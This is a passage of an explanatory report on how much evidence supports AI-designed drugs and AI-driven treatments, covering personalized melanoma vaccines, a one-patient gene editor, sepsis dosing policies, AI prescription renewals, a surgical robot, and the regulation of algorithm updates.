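Factors other than AI could explain these drugs' success in phase 1. AI companies may have picked more familiar targets, which tend to be safer, or moved drugs forward that a large company would have dropped. A company can also call a phase 1 trial a success because it needs good news for investors. To separate the effect of AI from these factors, researchers would have to compare AI-designed drugs with ordinary drugs for similar diseases and targets.

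If we combine Jayatunga's rates with the FDA's figure of 25 to 30 per cent for phase 3, nine or ten of every hundred AI drugs that enter phase 1 would get through all three phases, compared with six or seven of every hundred drugs in general. That improvement would be worth billions to the industry, but about nine in ten AI drugs would still fail. An AI drug entering phase 2 would have a 10 to 12 per cent chance of getting through phases 2 and 3, far below the 43 per cent needed to justify skipping the trial in the earlier example.

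A newer, more encouraging figure comes from PYMNTS, which reported in 2026 that 45 per cent of drugs from AI companies advance from phase 2, compared with 29 per cent across the industry, and warned that the clinical data are limited. The figure is hard to interpret without the number of drugs behind it. If nine of 20 drugs advanced, the true rate could be anywhere from 23 to 68 per cent. About 67 drugs would have to finish phase 2 for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 45 per cent rate from a 29 per cent one. The figure also counts drugs that companies decided to advance, which isn't quite the same as counting successful trials.

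Specialists remain unconvinced. In August 2026, a critique in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* argued that clinically meaningful improvements were still lacking. According to City News Service's summary of it, much of the field has become good at modelling data but has not proved that its models lead to better decisions about drugs. Ren, whose company would gain from claiming otherwise, agrees that AI drugs have not yet succeeded more often than others. He thinks the main reason is that too few have finished late-stage testing.

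The evidence that AI saves time before trials is stronger, though much of it comes from the companies themselves. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company now takes an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a candidate drug, compared with two and a half to four years elsewhere. This saves money and lets companies send more candidates into trials, but it doesn't make any of them more likely to work.

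### Whether any of these drugs resembles drug K

Drug K works, and nobody can explain how. None of the real drugs fits that description yet.

Zasocitinib comes closest to having the evidence, but people understand it unusually well. Studies of human genes had linked TYK2 to psoriasis, and in 2022 the FDA approved deucravacitinib, which also targets TYK2. Chemists can also explain why zasocitinib barely affects JAK1, a related enzyme. According to *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, the drug binds to TYK2 about 1.3 million times as tightly as to JAK1 because of a single amino acid that differs between the two enzymes.

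Like drug K, rentosertib is not fully understood, but there is much less evidence that it works. Nobody can fully follow the calculations that led the AI system to put TNIK near the top of its list of possible targets. But scientists could then study TNIK in the ordinary way, and they found that it helps to activate fibroblasts, the cells that produce scar tissue, and that blocking it reduces scarring in animals. In the 71-patient trial, the blood levels of several proteins linked to scarring also fell. Scientists still can't explain why lung capacity would rise when existing drugs only slow its decline, and the rise may be due to chance.

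Scientists also had a reasonable explanation of how each of the two failed drugs might help. They knew that VRG50635 blocked PIKfyve and that tempol neutralised reactive oxygen, but they didn't know whether these effects would make any difference to patients.

An unexplained cure is less likely than one might expect, because most AI drug companies currently choose a target first and then look for a molecule that acts on it. They therefore know the first step of the mechanism before anyone makes the drug. A cure like drug K is more likely to come from a search that skips the target and looks only for a good result, like the one that found REC-994 from pictures of cells or the laboratory screening that found the antibiotic enterololin. An AI system that could predict patients' recoveries directly from a molecule's structure would not need a target, but building one would take far more data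 from human trials than anyone has today.

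## Treatments that differ for every patient

Drug K is one molecule, so researchers could give it to a thousand people and count how many did well. A vaccine made for one patient's tumour, or a dose calculated for one patient's blood pressure at a particular moment, might never be given to anyone else. Researchers can't test such treatments the same way, but they can test the process that produces them.

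Let *f* be the process and *x* everything it takes in about a patient, so that *f(x)* is the treatment the patient gets. A trial that randomly assigns patients to the process or to a comparison estimates:

*average outcome with f(x) − average outcome with the comparison*

This comparison is as fair as the one in drug K's trial, but the average now covers many treatments as well as many patients. The process could do well overall even if one in ten of the treatments it produces is useless. The result also applies only to *f* as it was during the trial, so if engineers change *f*, patients will get treatments from an untested process.

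### Cancer vaccines made for one patient

The best evidence for such a process comes from intismeran autogene, a melanoma treatment from Moderna and Merck. Mutations in cancer cells alter some of their proteins, and cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, where immune cells can detect them. Fragments found only on the cancer are called neoantigens. Intismeran uses mRNA, a set of genetic instructions, to make the patient's cells produce up to 34 of her tumour's neoantigens so that her immune system learns to attack them.

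To choose the 34, a laboratory first sequences DNA from the tumour and from the patient's blood, and software lists the mutations found only in the tumour. According to Dermatology Times' *Personalized mRNA Vaccine Marks a New Chapter in Melanoma Treatment* (2026), these mutations include changes to single letters of DNA, shifts in how the cell reads a gene, and errors in how it splices the gene's message together.

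The list of possible targets is then enormous. The fragments that matter most are usually 8 to 11 amino acids long. If a mutation changes one amino acid, up to 8 + 9 + 10 + 11 = 38 fragments contain the change. A person has up to six types of the HLA molecules that display such fragments, and each type holds different ones. One mutation can therefore give 228 combinations of fragment and HLA type, and a tumour with 400 such mutations about 91,000. Models trained on laboratory data predict which fragments the tumour will display and which are likely to provoke an immune response, and the company puts the highest-ranked ones into the mRNA. Merck's Jane Healy told BioSpace that machine learning is "very much part of the algorithm" (*Merck, Moderna shares fall as cancer vaccine disappoints after data leak*, 2026).

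A person could confirm that a chosen mutation is in the tumour, but could not check by hand that the algorithm had picked the best 34 targets.

The phase 3 trial enrolled 1,137 people whose surgeons had removed all their visible melanoma but who had a high risk of its returning. All of them received pembrolizumab, a drug that releases a brake on the immune system. Researchers randomly assigned 757 to have intismeran as well and 380 to have a placebo, according to Europa Press' *Una vacuna personalizada contra el melanoma combinada con inmunoterapia reduce el riesgo* (2026). Steinzor (2026), in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, gives the main results:

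| Outcome | Intismeran | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive after two years with no recurrence | 82.2% | 70.0% | 0.58 (0.45 to 0.75) |
| Alive after two years with no distant spread | 88.5% | 80.2% | 0.62 (0.45 to 0.85) |

A hazard ratio of 0.58 means that, at any given time, patients on intismeran had recurrences or died at 58 per cent of the rate in the placebo group. After two years, about one in eight patients on intismeran was alive and free of cancer but would not have been on pembrolizumab alone.

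Too few patients have died to know yet whether those on intismeran live longer. In an earlier trial with five years of follow-up, Merck (2026) reported a hazard ratio for death of 0.47, but the confidence interval of 0.17 to 1.35 is compatible with anything from five-sixths fewer deaths to a third more. In the phase 3 trial, about half the patients on intismeran had a fever, compared with 8 per cent on placebo, and 23.6 per cent had a severe adverse event, compared with 20.3 per cent on placebo.

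The two groups did equally well for the first six months, while patients were still having their injections. After that, the hazard ratio was 0.42. This later comparison leaves out patients whose cancer had already returned, so random assignment no longer fully ensures that the groups are comparable. But the researchers had planned the comparison in advance, and the delay in benefit makes sense if the immune system needs time to respond.

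Some patients never received a dose. When researchers excluded people who hadn't started intismeran or placebo as planned, the hazard ratio fell from 0.58 to 0.51. The 0.51 figure is closer to the effect of the injections themselves, while 0.58 measures the effect of deciding to have a vaccine made, including cases where the patient never gets it. A patient who has just had surgery needs the 0.58 figure, because she can't know whether her vaccine will be ready before her cancer returns.

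The trial didn't test how well the algorithm chooses mutations to target. The comparison group received a placebo, so the results would look the same if a vaccine against 34 of each patient's mutations, picked at random, worked just as well. To test the algorithm's choices, researchers would have to assign patients to vaccines whose targets came from rival methods. Moderna's engineers have reason to care about this, but a patient mainly needs to know that the whole process helps. She might also want to know whether immunotherapy before surgery would help as much. Steinzor reports that analysts at RBC Capital Markets have asked this, but the trial didn't compare the vaccine with that approach.

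The results have since appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In November 2026, Moderna (2026) said it was preparing to sell intismeran if regulators approve it.

### Licensing a product with a variable part

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, proposed in its February 2025 *Draft guideline on individualised mRNA cancer immunotherapies* that a single licence could cover every patient in the target group, although each receives different mRNA. Part of the mRNA molecule and the ingredients of the fatty particles that carry it stay the same for every patient. If a company changes either, the MHRA will treat the result as a new product and expect new laboratory tests, but the earlier tests still count if only the patient's own targets differ.

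Rare side effects would be especially hard to trace. The MHRA notes that different neoantigens might cause different harms, and wants companies to plan how they would link a harm to a particular neoantigen. Suppose one patient's vaccine includes a neoantigen that resembles a protein in the heart, and her immune system attacks both. If no other patient's vaccine includes that neoantigen, there will never be a second case to compare with hers, however many people take the product.

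Something like this has happened with a stronger treatment, immune cells engineered to attack a protein on patients' tumours. In 2013, researchers reported that two patients had died after receiving the cells, and then found that the cells also recognised titin, a protein in heart muscle. Laboratory work on the mechanism identified titin, which counting cases could not have done. Companies can use software to search for such resemblances before they make a vaccine, and the MHRA includes safety screening by computer among the design steps. An ordinary trial can't replace this use of mechanistic evidence, because the harm is specific to one patient's version of the treatment.

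### A gene editor for one baby

KJ Muldoon was born in Pennsylvania in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency. His liver lacked a working enzyme that helps clear ammonia, which the body produces when it breaks down protein and which can damage the brain. About half of babies with this form of the disease die in early infancy.

Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, Kiran Musunuru and their colleagues in Philadelphia spent six months making a treatment for KJ alone. It was a base editor, a molecular tool that changes one letter of DNA, and it corrected a mutation in one of his two faulty copies of the gene. People, not an AI system, designed it. The team tested it in cells with KJ's mutation and in mice, and tested its safety in monkeys. The FDA gave permission within a week of the application, and KJ received the first of three doses in February 2025.

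Within seven weeks he could eat more protein, and his doctors had halved the dose of a medicine that removes ammonia. He went home in June. His doctors considered a liver biopsy too dangerous, so nobody knows how many of his liver cells the editor corrected. The evidence of benefit comes from one child with no comparison group, but his disease does not normally improve by itself, and his doctors knew which fault they were trying to repair.

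The FDA has since tried to turn such cases into a general method. Prasad and Makary described a "plausible mechanism" approach in November 2025, and the agency issued a draft guidance the next February. According to OTS's *FDAs Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026), the draft includes the five elements from their article:

- The company identifies a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality that is clearly linked to the disease.
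- The treatment acts on that abnormality or on something close to it in the chain of causes.
- Doctors know well how the disease progresses without treatment.
- There is confirmation that the treatment reached its target and changed it.
- Patients' health or the course of their disease improves.

The FDA's plausible mechanism framework is for diseases with too few patients for a randomised trial, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). A Federal Register notice (2026) says the FDA mainly discusses gene editing and RNA-based treatments, though the ideas may apply to others. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* stresses that companies must still meet the ordinary legal standards. In June 2026, the FDA's website still listed its guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible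 Mechanism Framework* (2026), as a non-binding draft.

Under this approach, understanding the mechanism partly takes the place of a large trial. This substitution is easier to defend for a disease caused by one faulty gene than for most others, because the explanation has few steps. If there are two independent steps, each 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that both are right is 81 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the five steps in the earlier example. Drug K would not meet even the first two conditions, because nobody knows what it acts on.

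An AI-designed gene editor might meet them. Even if nobody could explain why the system produced one design rather than another, scientists could read the editor's sequence, see which part of the gene it matches, and check in cells whether it makes the right change. The system's opacity would therefore matter less than for drug K.

But a treatment can be unsafe even when researchers know what it does at its target. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial of gene therapy for a disorder closely related to KJ's. Researchers understood what the added gene was supposed to do, but his immune system reacted severely to the virus that delivered it.

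Evidence about such dangers can build up across patients if their treatments share parts. KJ's doctors want to treat other children with the same kind of editor and delivery particles, changing mainly the part that finds the mutation. If 60 children receive the same particles and none has a serious reaction to them, then by the rule of three, the risk of such a reaction is probably no higher than one in 20. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a company could study several edits of one gene under a single application and use mechanistic evidence to support further versions. The FDA would then judge the process as well as each editor. Each version would still need its own laboratory tests for harms specific to it, such as unwanted changes elsewhere in the patient's DNA.

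### A policy for treating sepsis

Unlike these products, treatment policies use familiar drugs, and only the decisions are new. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors raise these patients' blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that tighten blood vessels), but they disagree about how much of each to give.

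The researchers used 48 measurements from the records of about 17,000 intensive care patients to sort the patients' conditions into 750 states. They divided the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gave 25 possible choices every four hours. The program then learned which choices in each state tended to lead to survival. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given.

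No patient received treatment from the AI Clinician in this study. The researchers estimated how well it would have done by giving more weight to past patients whose doctors had happened to treat them as it would have. Each patient's weight is:

*w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × …*

Here *s* is the patient's state at each decision, and *a* is the treatment the doctors chose. *π* is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment, and *b* is the probability that doctors would. The policy's score is the average of all the patients' outcomes, weighted by *w*.

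This method can be fair in principle, but each weight is a product of many numbers, so most weights may be close to zero. Suppose the policy recommends one treatment at each decision, and doctors choose that treatment half the time. Over three days there are 18 decisions, and the chance that the doctors match all 18 is 0.5¹⁸, or one in 262,144. A set of 17,000 records would probably include no patient treated entirely as the policy recommends. Researchers can soften the policy so that near matches count a little, but a few unusual patients may then determine the score. Omer Gottesman and colleagues made this criticism of such evaluations.

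Komorowski and colleagues also reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues warned that even a bad policy can produce this pattern. A policy of never giving vasopressors, for example, would match the treatment of patients who received none, and they did well mainly because they weren't very ill. The patients whose treatment differed most from the policy received very large doses, and many of them died because they were already gravely ill.

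Researchers can adjust for how ill patients were, but only with what the records contain. A doctor may notice that a patient is grey and confused without anyone entering it in a form the program can use. Mukundan and colleagues set out a standard formula for the error this causes. Let *X₁* be whether a patient received a drug and *X₂* a fact that the analysis leaves out. If *β₁* is the drug's true effect on the outcome, *β₂* the effect of the missing fact and *b₁* the effect that the analysis finds, then:

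*b₁ − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)*

Suppose a vasopressor lowers the risk of death by five percentage points, and looking gravely ill raises it by 40. Half the patients who get the drug look gravely ill, compared with a fifth of the others. When *X₁* is either yes or no, the fraction on the right is the difference between those two shares, 0.3. The error is then 40 × 0.3 = 12 points, so a drug that lowers deaths by five points seems to raise them by seven. More records of the same kind would make researchers more confident in this estimate without correcting the error.

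### When to start vasopressin

In a 2025 study in *JAMA*, Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues addressed a narrower question about treating septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors usually begin with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin, but they don't agree on when. The researchers trained a program on data from 3,608 patients in California to derive a rule for starting vasopressin, then checked the rule against the records of more than 10,000 others at 227 US hospitals.

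The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of patients, while doctors started it in 31 per cent. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjustment for other differences, patients whose doctors acted as the rule recommends had 19 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 27 per cent).

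This is stronger evidence than the AI Clinician had. It comes from many hospitals, and doctors' treatment can differ from the policy in fewer ways when the policy only decides when to start one drug than when it chooses two doses every four hours. But the missing facts about patients could still make the results misleading, and the rule differs most from ordinary practice for patients who rarely got vasopressin, for whom the records contain the least evidence. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin are less encouraging. In one with 778 patients, 35 per cent of those on vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 39 per cent of those on norepinephrine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That trial didn't use the new rule's timing, so it doesn't refute the rule.

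No one seems to have published a randomised trial of the rule itself. A trial would be practical, because septic shock is common and patients' outcomes are known within weeks. If 30 per cent of patients would die without the rule and using it lowered the odds of death by 19 per cent, researchers would need about 1,800 patients in each group. They would need more if doctors in the comparison group already followed the rule for some patients.

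Learned policies have been tried on patients in other fields. In 2023, Guangyu Wang and colleagues reported testing a policy for setting insulin doses on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, whose average blood sugar fell. The trial showed that staff could use the policy, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the policy did better than doctors. Blood sugar responds within hours, so staff can notice and correct a bad dose. A bad decision about vasopressin is much harder to recognise in one patient, because many people with septic shock die despite good care.

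### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state runs a programme that relaxes certain rules so companies can try out AI. The system asks patients about their health and can renew about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It can't renew opioids or drugs for attention deficit disorder, and it is supposed to refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

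Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system can handle that class by itself. If the doctors find no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2 per cent. Among 100,000 renewals, that would mean 1,200 serious mistakes. The doctors might also miss some mistakes in those 250, since doctors who see an AI system's answer first tend to go along with it.

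Before the programme began, Doctronic compared its system with doctors in 500 online urgent-care consultations. The system's main diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the doctor's in 99.2 per cent. The consultations were for new complaints, not renewals. The comparison also measured agreement rather than patient outcomes, so a case in which both the doctor and the system overlooked a failing kidney could still count as a match.

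Renewals are still a sensible place to start. A doctor has already chosen each drug and the patient has taken it, so the system decides only whether to continue. Many patients also stop taking useful medicines when a prescription runs out. To test whether the system helps, Utah could offer it to a random selection of patients and compare their hospital admissions, missed doses and dangerous drug combinations with those of patients who weren't offered it.

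### A robot and eight gallbladders

Procedures have the least evidence from patients. In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out part of a gallbladder operation without human control. They had trained its AI system on recordings of surgeons working on pig organs. One part of the system uses camera images to produce instructions in words, such as to grip the duct, and another turns them into movements.

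The robot had to clip the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder and cut between the clips, which takes 17 steps. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders and corrected some of its own movements, though it was slower than a surgeon. It also succeeded when the researchers changed its starting position and used dye to make the tissue look bloody.

All eight gallbladders came from dead pigs. The tissue didn't bleed or move with breathing, and the robot didn't have to get into the abdomen, separate the gallbladder from the liver or deal with an emergency. Nobody tested whether a patient would recover. Even on organs like these, eight successes are weak evidence of reliability. A robot that failed 31 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

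In ordinary keyhole surgery, surgeons injure the main bile duct in about three of every 1,000 operations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot's rate was no higher, researchers would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury. A surgeon could protect patients by supervising those operations, ready to take over at any time. But researchers would be testing the robot and the surgeon together, and would have to count each time the surgeon took over to learn what the robot might do alone.

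### What people have checked so far

| Treatment | What people verified | Who did it | What an update would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intismeran | Fewer recurrences in a randomised trial | The companies and doctors at the trial's hospitals | The trial used the old algorithm, so the company must justify the change |
| KJ's gene editor | The edit in cells and animals, then improvement in one child | His doctors, with the FDA's permission | A new editor needs its own tests, but evidence on shared parts carries over |
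| AI Clinician and vasopressin rule | Estimated results from old records | The researchers who developed them | Researchers can repeat the estimates, with the same weaknesses |
| Doctronic's renewals | Agreement with doctors | The company and reviewing doctors | Earlier reviews cover only the earlier version |
| Surgical robot | Part of an operation on eight pig gallbladders | The researchers who built it | Researchers would need to repeat the experiments |

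Intismeran is the only one of these for which a large randomised trial has shown that the process helps patients. It is also the only one where the people making treatment decisions had good evidence about the result even though they could not see most of what the algorithm had considered. The sepsis policies need such a trial more than KJ's editor does, because nobody can trace a recommended dose to a single fault and check that the dose repairs it.

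### Changing the algorithm after the trial

Unlike Drug K, which can't change without becoming a different molecule, an algorithm can change overnight, and its developers will often have good reasons to change it. MarketBeat's *Moderna Prepares Cancer Therapy Filing With Merck as Vaccine Growth Outlook Rises* reports that Moderna plans to analyse the phase 3 data with AI and may use the results to improve the software that selects intismeran's targets. The new version might be better, but it would not be the one that selected targets for the 757 patients.

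The MHRA wants companies to keep the design steps fixed during the main trial. If they change anything afterwards, they must explain why the trial's results still apply. They should also record which version of the AI chose the targets for each batch, so that researchers can later compare patients whose vaccines came from different versions. The agency says algorithms that keep learning while in use are not currently compatible with UK rules on medical devices. The MHRA's *Executive summary of response to consultation feedback* says the agency may regulate the design step under manufacturing rules instead, and confirms that companies will have to study long-term safety after approval. The law firm CMS expected the final guideline later in 2026.

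Since 2022, Congress has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes to medical software in advance. The company describes what it will change, how it will test each change and what results would be good enough, and can then update the software within those limits without a new application. This works best if the tests measure something that matters to patients. A company can test a new version of a scan-reading program in an afternoon, using thousands of scans with known diagnoses. No such set of right answers exists for a cancer vaccine or a sepsis dose, because nobody knows how a past patient would have done on a different treatment.

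A new trial for every update would usually be impractical. Suppose a new version of intismeran's algorithm lost a quarter of the benefit, so that 79 per cent of patients instead of 82 per cent were alive without a recurrence after two years. Researchers would need about 2,600 patients on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, several times as many as the original trial enrolled. They could instead measure how strongly patients' immune cells respond to the chosen targets, which takes only weeks and requires far fewer people. But that response is a surrogate endpoint, and nobody has shown that a stronger response reliably means fewer recurrences.

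Algorithms that update continuously are even harder to test, because doctors would be using a different version by the time a trial ended. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) note a lack of randomised trials of diagnostic tools that keep learning in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a company compares each new version only with the one before it, and accepts it if it is at most two percentage points worse. After six updates, the whole 12-point benefit of intismeran could be gone, even though each update passed. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this. Once a treatment is in use, hospitals could also keep randomly assigning a small share of patients to the version that passed the trial. Too few patients would receive that version to judge any one update quickly, but over several years the comparison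 would show whether the updates had together made the treatment worse.
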